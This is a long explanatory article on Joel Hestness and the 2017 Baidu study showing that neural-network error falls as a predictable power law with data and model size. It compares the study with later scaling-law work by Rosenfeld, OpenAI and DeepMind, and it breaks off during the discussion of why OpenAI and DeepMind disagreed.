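# Joel Hestness and the early discovery that deep learning improves predictably with scale

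## Joel Hestness, Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and learning curves before 2017

Joel Hestness is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, change with their size and the amount of data they are trained on. His best-known work is *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, December 2017), from his time at the Chinese search company Baidu. The team trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and found that error decreased along the same simple kind of curve in all four. Extending such a curve gives a rough estimate of how much better a model will get with ten times the data, before anyone spends the money to train it. OpenAI published its better-known "scaling laws" for language models two years later.

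### Losses, curves and exponents

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them until the network's answers fit the examples. The number of parameters is the model's size. For text, researchers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For an ordinary network, it grows roughly as model size times the amount of data, because the network uses every parameter to process each example.

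People care about a model's generalization error, which is how often, or how badly, it errs on examples it was not trained on. For models that output probabilities, the usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over many answers. A model guessing blindly among 1,000 kinds of object gives the right one a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is about 6.9. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one half has a lower, and therefore better, loss of about 0.7.

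A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data, and each point on it is a separately trained model. (Engineers also plot the error of one model while its training runs. That is a different curve.) The learning curves in this story are power laws:

ε(m) = α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, ε is the error, and α is a constant that depends on the problem. The data exponent β (β_g in the 2017 paper) is a negative number. Multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope β.

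In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues work through one of the simplest cases, estimating the chance that a fair coin lands heads by counting flips. After m flips, the estimate is off by about 1/√(2πm) on average, which is 4 percentage points after 100 flips, 2 points after 400 and 0.4 points after 10,000. The error follows a power law in the number of flips with an exponent of −0.5, so four times the data halves the error.

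Small changes in the exponent can greatly change how much data it takes to halve the error. An exponent of −1 requires twice the data, −0.5 requires four times as much, and −0.07, close to the 2017 paper's measurement for language models that predict the next word, requires about 20,000 times as much.

Real learning curves eventually level off, because mislabeled examples and randomness in the data leave an error that no amount of data or computation can remove. The formula represents this irreducible error with a constant, γ: ε(m) = α · m^β + γ. The same constant appears when a model of fixed size reaches its capacity, so researchers usually enlarge the model along with the data. The best model size also follows a power law, and its model-size exponent (β_p in the paper) is positive and usually below 1. If the exponent is 0.7, ten times the data requires a model about five times as large,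 and therefore about fifty times the compute.

A scaling law is any fitted formula of this family that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute. Later researchers used such formulas to study how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. The division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

### From chip simulators to Cerebras

Before he worked on deep learning, Hestness studied computer architecture, the design of processors and of the connections between their parts. According to his homepage, he earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked toward a PhD for four and a half years at the University of Texas at Austin, and then transferred back to Wisconsin, where he finished the degree in December 2016. Stephen Keckler, with whom he had begun research in Austin, stayed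 on as his adviser alongside Wisconsin's David Wood.

Computer architects can rarely build a chip just to test an idea, so they simulate one, and Hestness wrote simulation tools. Netrace, from 2010, helps test the networks that carry messages between the parts of a single chip. Replaying messages recorded from a real program tests such a network with little computation, but a plain recording doesn't show which messages had to wait for earlier ones to arrive. Netrace tracks these dependencies and enforces them in the replay. gem5-gpu, which Jason Power, Hestness and three others published in 2014, combined gem5, a general simulator of computer systems, with GPGPU-Sim, a simulator of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which deep learning researchers train their models.

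Hestness's dissertation, *Synchronization and Coordination in Heterogeneous Processors* (2016), deals with how ordinary processor cores and GPU cores on the same chip synchronize and exchange data. Much of it is measurement. Before proposing new circuits, he ran existing GPU programs and recorded where the time and memory traffic went, which architects call workload characterization. Hestness and his co-authors describe the 2017 paper as a "large scale empirical characterization" of error and model size, and it reads much like the same exercise with neural networks as the workload. One of those co-authors, Newsha Ardalani, appears in the dissertation's acknowledgments as a colleague from Madison.

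At Baidu his job was to spread the training of deep learning models over large computing systems. The program entry for his September 2018 talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)* (2018), gives his title as systems research scientist. He later moved to Cerebras Systems, a company that makes a single very large chip for machine learning. In May 2024 a TWIML AI podcast episode, *Powering AI with the World's Largest Computer Chip with Joel Hestness* (2024), introduced him as principal research scientist and lead of the core machine learning team at Cerebras. An undated profile, TWIML AI's *Joel Hestness*, gives the same title and also lists earlier work at AMD Research and NVIDIA Research. He was still training large models in 2026. *Jais 2* (2026) lists him among the core contributors for training and infrastructure. It is the technical report on a family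 of Arabic-centered language models from Cerebras, the company Inception and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The list of contributors doesn't include job titles, so May 2024 is the last firm date for his title.

### What a chip designer gains

A new chip takes years to design, so its designers have to predict what people will be running when it arrives. Learning curves let them calculate part of this. Once they pick a target accuracy, the data exponent gives the amount of data needed to reach it, and the model-size exponent gives the number of parameters. Those two numbers determine the compute and much of the memory required. When the Baidu team hit the limits of their own machines, it was most often because the largest models no longer fit in a GPU's memory.

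The exponents also differ from task to task, so the same faster chip improves accuracy more in some applications than in others, and Hestness and colleagues suggest using this to decide which applications to build for. They also suggest that if a new kind of network runs badly on current chips, a designer can estimate how much accuracy a dedicated circuit would add and weigh that against other uses of the hardware.

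Their last example concerns shortcuts that make a network faster but somewhat less accurate, such as storing numbers with fewer digits or dropping many of the network's connections. They suggest that accuracy losses of up to 20% "might be easily recoverable" if the extra speed lets developers train bigger models on more data. How easily depends on the exponent. If a shortcut raises the error by 20% and the data exponent is −0.3, roughly that of the paper's image and speech models, 1.8 times the data makes up for it. With an exponent of −0.07, closer to that of language models at the time, it takes about 13.5 times the data. If the model-size exponent is 0.7 in both cases, the shortcut has to speed up the arithmetic about threefold to break even in the first case and more than eightyfold in the second. Their optimism therefore seems fair for speech and images but unrealistic for language models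 of that period.

### The speech lab

Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab was part of the AI effort led by Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist. His AI group had about 1,300 people, according to Kisaco Research's *AI Summit Speaker Hall of Fame*. The lab specialized early on in speech. Until about 2014 or 2015, voice search in Baidu's search bar used an older generation of machine learning. The lab replaced it with Deep Speech (2014), followed by Deep Speech 2 (2016). Earlier recognizers chained together stages that engineers had designed by hand, whereas these systems use one network to turn sound directly into letters. Deep Speech 2 was trained on 11,940 hours of labeled recordings, or 8 million utterances. By 2018 the lab also had Deep Speech 3 and a speech generator, Deep Voice 3.

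This kind of work requires many GPUs. The 2017 study alone used roughly 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to 50 GPUs running nonstop for a year, and its longest training runs lasted six weeks.

Deep Speech 2, whose first author was Dario Amodei, already contained a learning curve. Its team trained a model of 68 million parameters on varying amounts of speech and recorded the word error rate, a measure of how many words the system gets wrong. Hestness and colleagues later described the improvement as a power law. However, the experiment covered only one application and one model size, and the error of a fixed-size model must eventually level off as the training data grows.

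In a 2024 interview, Greg Diamos, a founding member of the lab and a co-author of the 2017 paper, described how this grew into a research program. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the lab, ran sweeps over the speech system's settings, and one of the resulting plots showed its quality improving with data and model size so regularly that a simple equation could fit the trend. After the speech project succeeded, Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers and decided they should investigate the plot. For about a year they tried to reproduce the effect and to make it fail, on image recognition, other speech models and language models, which speech recognizers then used as a sort of spell check. Diamos said they "absolutely could not break it."

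Diamos gave this account many years later, and some details conflict with the paper. He dates it to 2016, a year too early. He also recalls finding a theoretical explanation after consulting experts, while the paper describes its exponents as unexplained and calls for more theoretical work. His outline is still believable because the tasks he lists match those in the paper.

Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, remembers the same trend more vaguely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, he describes joining Baidu in late 2014 as a newcomer to the field and asking what would happen if the speech networks had more layers and more data. The networks kept getting better. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he says, and he thought the trend might be a quirk of speech recognition. He says he concluded that language was the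 place to try it only in 2017, after seeing early results from OpenAI's language model GPT-1. The two accounts are broadly consistent, with people in the lab having a hunch, then a plot, and some time later a systematic study, but it isn't clear from them who noticed the trend first.

### What was known before 2017

Theorists had expected power laws for decades. Some proved upper limits on a learner's error after a given number of examples. These proofs needed strong assumptions, such as that some model in the family fits the data perfectly, or that the examples far outnumber what the model could memorize. Real applications often break both assumptions, and the limits are then too loose to be of much use.

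Another line of research used methods from statistical physics to calculate the expected average error. Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues showed in 1992 that this error should fall as training data grows, with an exponent of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on the assumptions about the problem. Others got similar results for simple networks. Most of this theory pointed to −0.5 or −1, which is much steeper than nearly everything the Baidu group later measured. The theorists correctly predicted the shape of the curve but not its slope, which affects how much a project has to spend on data.

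Researchers had also measured learning curves in practice, mostly for one task at a time. At Bell Labs in 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues used them to predict how a classifier would do on a large training set from its errors on smaller ones, to avoid wasting computing time on poor candidates. The idea is very close to that of the Baidu work, which does not cite it.

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained models on portions of a billion-word collection of text to choose between words that writers confuse. Hestness and colleagues consider this method similar to their own and think the models' errors appear to follow a power law. Banko and Brill also reported that the models had to grow "log-linearly" with the data. Hestness's group re-estimated that growth as a power law with an exponent of about 0.72.

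Chen Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2017, in the study closest in time to Baidu's. They found that accuracy in image recognition rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, a result the Baidu authors call curious. A logarithmic gain adds the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in data, so it cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually pass 100%. A power law instead removes the same fraction of the remaining error each time. Over a short range, the two are hard to tell apart. With an exponent of −0.07, an error of 50% falls to 42.6%, then 36.2%, then 30.8% over three tenfold increases. With a little noise in the measurements, these drops of 7.4, 6.4 and 5.4 points could easily look equal.

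## What the 2017 Baidu paper measured and found

Hestness and colleagues needed a wide range of data sizes to tell a power law from a logarithm, so they looked for datasets so large that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the examples would still be enough for useful experiments. For each dataset, they picked an architecture (a network's kinds of layers and how they connect) that had recently given the best published results, and reproduced those results first.

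Next they shuffled the training set, so that any slice would resemble the whole, and cut it into shards. Each shard was about twice the size of the one before: 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with the shards.

Finding the right model size for each shard was laborious and presumably took much of the 50 years of GPU time. On the smallest shard, the team tried many combinations of layer count and layer width and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They then guessed how much bigger the best model for the next shard would be, trained a range of models around that size, kept the best one, and repeated the process for each larger shard. In most cases they also varied the batch size (how many examples the network processes between updates) and the learning rate (how big each update is). They mostly switched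 off techniques that keep a network from memorizing its examples, because these change how much a network of a given size can hold.

This leaves the best model for each shard. Plotting these models' errors against shard size on logarithmic axes gives a line whose slope is the data exponent. Plotting their parameter counts the same way gives the model-size exponent.

### The exponents

Most of the networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The team also tested recurrent highway networks, which apply several layers of processing to each item, and ResNets, image networks with connections that skip layers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents and assume that the straight line continues.

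| Task | Network | Measure of error | Data exponent | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | loss | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next word | recurrent highway network | loss | −0.070 | 4.7% | 20,000 times |
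| Predicting the next character | recurrent highway network | loss | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Classifying ImageNet photos | ResNet | wrong first guess (top-1 error) | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Classifying ImageNet photos | ResNet | loss | −0.350 | 22% | 7 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Speech recognition | LSTM with attention | wrong characters | −0.296 | 19% | 10 times |

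For the LSTM word model, doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.066, or about 0.955, a 4.5% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.066) times the data, or about 36,000 times. The size of the best word models grew with the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.69, so ten times the data requires 10^0.69, or 4.9, times the parameters. Halving the loss therefore requires a model about 1,400 times as large and roughly 50 million times the compute. Halving the top-1 error of an image classifier takes only 9 times the data. ResNets also grow more slowly, with a model-size exponent of 0.573, so ten times the images requires 3.7 times the parameters.

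The 36,000 figure comes from extending a straight line and is not a forecast. The word models were trained on 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word dataset, a 400-fold range. The ImageNet subsets ranged from 1 to 800 images per class, but models trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did little better than guessing, so the power law for images rests on only a 32-fold range.

Comparisons between tasks also depend on the measure. When the team counted a ResNet as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses, the exponent steepened from −0.309 to −0.488 for the same networks and photos. But the gap between images and language is just as wide when both are scored by loss (−0.350 against −0.066), so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain it.

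### Where the curve bends

Hestness and colleagues sketch a learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a model can only guess, and the curve is flat. In the middle region, error falls as a power law. The curve then flattens again as the model approaches irreducible error. They saw this last region only in toy problems.

A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. The smallest Deep Speech 2 model plotted, with 1.7 million parameters, stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. In translation, the team trained two fixed-size models, with 17 and 48 million parameters, on every shard. A power law plus a constant fitted both curves to within 0.6%, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. The composite curve, made of the best model for each shard, stayed straight for longer but had a slope of only −0.128.

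The composite curves are flatter than the fixed-size fits even though they use the best model at each training set size, probably because they were fitted without a constant. In the fixed-size fits, the exponent describes only the part of the error above the constant, so the slope of the total error on a log-log plot is the exponent times that part's share of the total. If the exponent is −0.3 and 40% of the error lies above the constant, the slope at that point is −0.12. The composite exponents therefore aren't directly comparable with exponents from fits that include a constant, as many in the later literature do.

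For language, the constant (the irreducible loss) is certainly not zero. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of it for web text, which range from about 1.7 to 2.0 per token. At a loss of 1.9, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of 15%. The 2017 paper measured loss per word or character rather than per token, but its straight line must still bend somewhere, because loss cannot fall below the constant.

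Some of the 2017 curves bent away from the trend on the largest shards. Word models left it at about 10% of the Billion Word data and character models at about 2%. The team attributed this to bad settings, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap, which is decent evidence for that explanation. However, a constant irreducible error would cause the same kind of bend, and treating every point above the line as badly tuned makes the line hard to refute. The team could not test much further because the largest models were already running out of GPU memory.

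The word-model results are also slightly inconsistent. Hestness and colleagues describe the exponents of the LSTMs and the recurrent highway network as "almost exactly the same", at −0.0656 give or take 1%, but their summary table lists −0.066 and −0.070, a difference of 6%. Across the 400-fold range of data, this separates the two losses by only about 2.4%, so it hardly matters for what they measured. It matters more for extrapolation, because halving the loss would take 36,000 times the data with the first exponent and 20,000 times with the second.

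The more serious gap is that none of the networks was a transformer, the 2017 architecture that today's language models are built on.

### Does a better architecture steepen the curve?

The paper's boldest claim is that better architectures and optimizers (the procedures that update a network's parameters) lower the learning curve without making it steeper. Lowering the curve has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor. If the exponent is −0.094, for example, cutting the loss by 5% at every dataset size is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. The benefit of a steeper curve would instead grow with the dataset. If the claim is right, researchers can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones, as Hestness and colleagues suggest.

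The team's evidence is a handful of comparisons. In word-level language modeling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had nearly the same data exponent. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate. The two speech systems, which have quite different architectures, had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. For character models, the team compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The exponents were −0.0936 and −0.0954, and Adam's curve was about 5% lower.

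These are close matches, but the pairs of architectures are all closely related recurrent networks. In the discussion, the authors write that improvements such as depth "might not improve the power-law exponent". The evidence supports this cautious claim better than the one in the conclusion, where they state that architecture and optimizer changes do not affect the exponent.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, ran the closest direct test of the 2017 claim, using machine translation. They trained three kinds of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs: a standard transformer, a hybrid with an LSTM in place of the half that produces the translation, and a single-stack transformer of the type used in GPT models. The same data exponent fitted all three. Filtering the data or adding random noise barely changed the exponent,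 but back-translated data, where one side of each sentence pair is machine-translated, made it clearly worse. The results support the 2017 claim and extend it to transformers, though Bansal and colleagues warn that it may not hold for very different architectures.

They also report that their exponents, about −0.25 to −0.3, are in the same range as Baidu's for translation. That is roughly true of Baidu's fixed-size fits, but not of the composite exponent in Baidu's summary table, −0.128.

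In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues studied a slightly different question, how loss falls with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best loss at each amount of compute. At least in this experiment, moving to transformers did steepen the curve, changing the exponent from −0.067 for LSTMs to −0.093 for a modern transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one.

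Most other changes had little effect on the scaling exponent. Removing four improvements made since 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding word position, only moved the transformer's exponent from −0.093 to −0.089. Adam and SGD also scaled about equally, as in the Baidu paper, although training with SGD was less stable.

This doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 paper, because a compute exponent depends on how both error and model size change with the amount of data. If error falls with dataset size m as m^β_g and the best model grows as m^β_p, compute grows as m^(1 + β_p), so error falls with compute at an exponent of β_g/(1 + β_p). An architecture can therefore change the compute exponent without changing the data exponent, by needing fewer extra parameters as the data grows. In a small example from the Baidu results, the four-layer LSTMs had the same data exponent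 as the two-layer ones but a model-size exponent of 0.78 instead of 0.69, which gives a compute exponent of about −0.037 instead of −0.039. Character models trained with Adam likewise needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with SGD. The compute exponent is usually the one that matters to someone paying for the training run. The idea that architecture only shifts the compute curve looks wrong for the biggest architectural change of the period.

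It is hard to say how wrong. Gundlach and colleagues used small models, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might help the LSTMs. They also trained their LSTM on stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the transformers, which could explain part of the gap. Extrapolation magnifies any such error. They estimate that all the algorithmic advances they studied had together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 by 2023. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller shifts that estimate to between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves are anchored to the measured range.

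A clearer counterexample, in which the data exponent itself varies with the architecture, comes from outside language. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. If a molecule is rotated, the forces rotate with it. Some architectures guarantee this by design, while others have to learn it from examples. The error of every design fell along a power law as the data grew, and the exponent was steeper for designs with more of this symmetry built in. Nobody knows of a comparably exact rule for English text, so designers of language models have less to build in.

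More recent work has found smaller changes in language models too. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, cite the Baidu paper as a source of the "conventional wisdom" they dispute. They start training with a shallower transformer and deepen it partway through by copying its middle layers. Compared with a standard transformer, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.30 at 10^18 operations and 1.55 at 10^20. The growing advantage indicates a steeper curve, though the growth is modest for a hundredfold increase in compute. A much larger run, with 7.4 billion parameters, did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. Making the network deeper from the start gave a constant advantage of about 1.08.

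They also tested a step that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the early ones. It steepened the curve only when they tuned the training settings for it. With settings borrowed from the standard transformer, the exponent did not improve. A study that finds equal exponents may therefore have missed a real difference because it tuned one of its models badly, and Hestness and colleagues had trouble tuning their largest models.

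As a rule of thumb for everyday tweaks, the 2017 claim has held up well. As a law it has not.

### Why the exponents have these values

Hestness and colleagues could not explain their exponents. They suspected that the structure of each problem was responsible, and published exact definitions of their tasks to help theorists. Several explanations now exist, most of them based on properties of the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, treat a network as fitting a smooth surface through its data, and relate the exponent for model size to the number of independent directions in which the data varies. With more directions, it takes more pieces to cover the surface at a given precision, so performance improves more slowly as the model grows. Other theories assume that a task consists of many separate skills, a few common and most rare. If the frequencies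 of the skills follow a power law and the model learns the common ones first, the loss also follows a power law.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted data exponents from measurements of the text, without fitting any parameters. A model can use a token n places back only if it has seen enough text to distinguish the correlation at that distance from chance. Correlations fade with distance as n^−b, and the noise in measuring them from m tokens shrinks as m^−0.5. Setting these equal shows that the usable distance grows as m^(1/(2b)). When a model uses n earlier tokens, its uncertainty about the next one exceeds the floor by an amount that shrinks as n^−g. Substituting the usable distance for n shows that the loss above the floor falls as m^(−g/(2b)).

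For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, they measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives an exponent of −0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was −0.141. Transformers they trained on each dataset followed curves consistent with the predictions. If the theory is right, a broad class of deep networks should have the same data exponent on a given text and differ only in how high their curves lie, much as Hestness and colleagues claimed. But the test covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current models work with 100,000 or more.

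Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue almost the reverse. They argue that the data exponent of large language models is always about −1/3 because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and that changing the data or the architecture changes only the height of the curve. Later fits of large transformers gave exponents of −0.28 and −0.37, which are close to −1/3.

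The Baidu word curves do not fit an exponent of −1/3. An irreducible constant could hide that exponent behind a slope of −0.066, but the slope would then have to shrink about fivefold between the smallest and largest shards, and the team reported a straight line. Liu and Gore limit their claim to large, well-trained models, which may exclude networks from 2017. Results with artificial text are harder to reconcile with their claim. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small transformers trained on sequences generated by a very simple network had an average data exponent of −0.55. The exponents for such sequences fell between those for natural language and those for text in which each word depends only on the one before.

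The optimizer may matter more than the Baidu comparison suggested. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how error falls with model size in a simplified network where only the last layer learns. On data with statistics resembling those of language, the exponent was −0.12 for plain gradient descent and −0.31 for a method that fully corrects for differences in scale between directions in the data. Their stand-in for Adam reached only −0.16, within the margin of error of plain gradient descent. The near-tie between SGD and Adam in 2017 is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about stronger optimizers. It is still unknown whether stronger optimizers steepen the curve for full-size language models.

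## How the paper was received and how it relates to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws

In March 2018 Adrian Colyer, who ran a blog summarizing computer science papers, reviewed the study by Hestness and colleagues and called it "really wonderful". He was mostly interested in what it meant for companies, which could estimate the return on collecting more data before paying for it. He compared testing designs on small datasets first to a startup looking for a product people want before it expands.

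Colyer also concluded that better architectures have limited impact compared with more data. This conclusion holds better for images than for language. With the 2017 exponents, an architecture that cuts the error by 5% helps an image classifier as much as about 18% more photos would, but it helps a word model as much as 2.2 times as much text would. Colyer had first written that more data leads to exponential improvement. A reader objected that under a power law each added example helps less than the last, and Colyer agreed and promised to correct the sentence.

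The Baidu team released the paper as a preprint, and it doesn't seem to have appeared later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

### One formula for model size and data

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues accepted the power law in data but pointed out that it could not predict the error of a specified model. They also objected that the Baidu team had to search at large scale for the best model for each dataset, which was prohibitively expensive.

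Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict the error of any combination of model and dataset from cheap, small runs. With D for the amount of data and N for the number of parameters, the core of their formula is:

error ≈ a/D^α + b/N^β + c

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to a limited model, and c is the irreducible error. If a developer keeps the same model and adds data, the first term shrinks toward zero and the error levels off at b/N^β + c. The error of the small Deep Speech 2 models had leveled off this way in 2017, but the Baidu paper has no equation linking that level to the model's size.

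For very small models or datasets, this sum can exceed the error of random guessing, which makes no sense, so Rosenfeld and colleagues pass it through a second function. Their full formula simplifies to ε₀ · x/√(x² + η²), where x is the sum, ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η is another fitted constant. When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1, so the error is close to that of random guessing. When x is much smaller than η, the error is proportional to x. This one equation covers all three regions of the learning curve that the Baidu team had sketched.

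They tested it on six image datasets and three text datasets, shrinking both the networks and the training sets in steps. On ImageNet and the text collection WikiText-103, they fitted the formula to models with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters and 1/8 of the data. Its predictions for larger scales were off by less than 5% on average. To save computation, they never retuned the training settings as the models grew. That worked over a 16-fold range of model size, but it is risky over larger ranges, since the Baidu team blamed poorly chosen settings when their largest models deviated from the trend line.

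### What OpenAI added

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper that made the term "scaling laws" famous in AI. They studied only language, but in much more detail than Hestness and his colleagues had.

| | Hestness and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Data, with a search for the best model at each step | Model size, data and compute |
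| Tasks | Translation, language, images, speech | Language |
| Main language networks | LSTMs and recurrent highway networks | Transformers |
| Range in language | 400-fold in data for word models | About 1,000-fold in data, 2-million-fold in model size, 100-million-fold in compute |
| Data exponent in language | −0.066 to −0.094 | −0.095 |
| Law for model size | The best word model grows as data^0.69 | Loss falls as size^−0.076 |
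| Law for compute | None stated | Loss falls as compute^−0.050 |
| Practical advice | Compare designs on small datasets, then scale up | Put most extra compute into a bigger model and stop training early |

Kaplan and colleagues write their three basic laws as follows:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is compute. N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. The first law applies when data is plentiful and the model is the bottleneck, the second when a large model has limited text, and the third when developers divide their compute optimally. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and using ten times the compute by about 11%. Like the Baidu fits for the best models, these formulas have no constant for irreducible loss, though Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge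 that the curves must eventually flatten.

The second law is the closest to Baidu's learning curve, but OpenAI measured it differently. OpenAI trained one network, with roughly 700 million parameters, on subsets of its web text and stopped each run when the test loss no longer improved. It did not look for the best network size for each subset.

The third law, which relates loss to compute, was the biggest addition. The Baidu exponents imply a similar law, with an exponent of about −0.039 for the LSTM word models, so ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 9%. Hestness and colleagues suggested using their curves to project compute needs, but they did not fit loss against compute or ask how best to use a fixed amount of it. Kaplan and colleagues did both. They advised stopping training when a model's loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with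 training to within 2% of that level, this reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large and 65% less compute.

They also fitted a joint formula for model size and data, as Rosenfeld and colleagues had done a few months earlier:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

In this fit, α_N is 0.076 and α_D is 0.103. The formula reduces to a power law in model size when data is unlimited, and to a power law in data when model size is unlimited. In their related-work section, Kaplan and colleagues note that their formula resembles Rosenfeld's, and they describe the 2017 Baidu paper and a 2019 follow-up as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also note that Baidu had found "super-linear scaling of dataset size with model size", whereas OpenAI found that data could grow more slowly than the model.

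### How much more data does a tenfold larger model need?

In the Baidu word-model experiments, the best model size grew as data^0.69. Data therefore grows as size^(1/0.69), so a model ten times as large corresponds to about 28 times the data. In OpenAI's joint formula for model size N and data D, keeping the two terms in proportion requires D to grow as N^(0.076/0.103), or N^0.74, so ten times the parameters require about 5.5 times the data.

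DeepMind gave a third answer in 2022. Its researchers concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained a language model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), it consistently beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute.

| Rule | Question it answers | Data for a tenfold larger model |
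|---|---|---|
| Baidu word models | Which model size does best on a given dataset? | 28 times |
| OpenAI, overfitting | How much data does a given model need before more would hardly help? | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI, compute | How should a fixed amount of compute be split? | 2.3 times |
| DeepMind, Chinchilla | How should a fixed amount of compute be split? | 10 times |

The Baidu rule does not account for compute, and it depends on how the team trained its networks. The team had mostly switched off the techniques that prevent memorization, so each dataset had a best network size, above which a network would do worse on new examples. OpenAI used one of those techniques in every run and stopped each run before overfitting set in. Under OpenAI's joint formula, a larger model always does at least slightly better on the same data, so there is no best size. The "super-linear" and "sub-linear" results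 therefore describe different quantities and can both be correct.

Under OpenAI's overfitting rule, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens of training data. This keeps the loss within about 0.02 of what unlimited data would give, which is roughly the difference between two runs with different random starting points. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, and one with ten billion needs about 126 billion. Chinchilla's rule gives a similar figure for the smaller model, 20 billion, but a much higher one for the larger model, 200 billion.

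Comparing 5.5 with 10 is still misleading, because OpenAI had a separate rule for allocating compute (C). It recommended growing the model as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, or only 2.3 times the data for a tenfold larger model. With ten times the compute, OpenAI's rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times the data, while Chinchilla's gives 3.2 times of each. The real conflict is between these two rules, since both specify how to divide compute between model size and data.

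Someone who used Baidu's word-model rule to decide how to use ten times as much compute would have trained a model 2.6 times as large on 3.9 times as much data. That split is closer to Chinchilla's than OpenAI's was, but probably by luck, because the Baidu team wasn't trying to minimize the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their compute law and data law conflicted. Under the compute law, data grows so slowly that large models must eventually overfit, and the predicted loss then falls below the minimum possible under the data law. They calculated that the two laws would cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), with a model of about a trillion parameters, but warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla used about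 6,800 petaflop-days, not far below the crossing. Under OpenAI's fit, the best model for that budget would have roughly 500 billion parameters or more, at least seven times as many as Chinchilla.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

DeepMind's explanation, which slides from the University of Maryland repeat, is about the learning rate. OpenAI trained nearly all its models for the same 250,000 updates, about 131 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero over the full run. A shorter run needs its learning rate lowered faster, so measurements taken partway through a long run may make short training look worse than it is.

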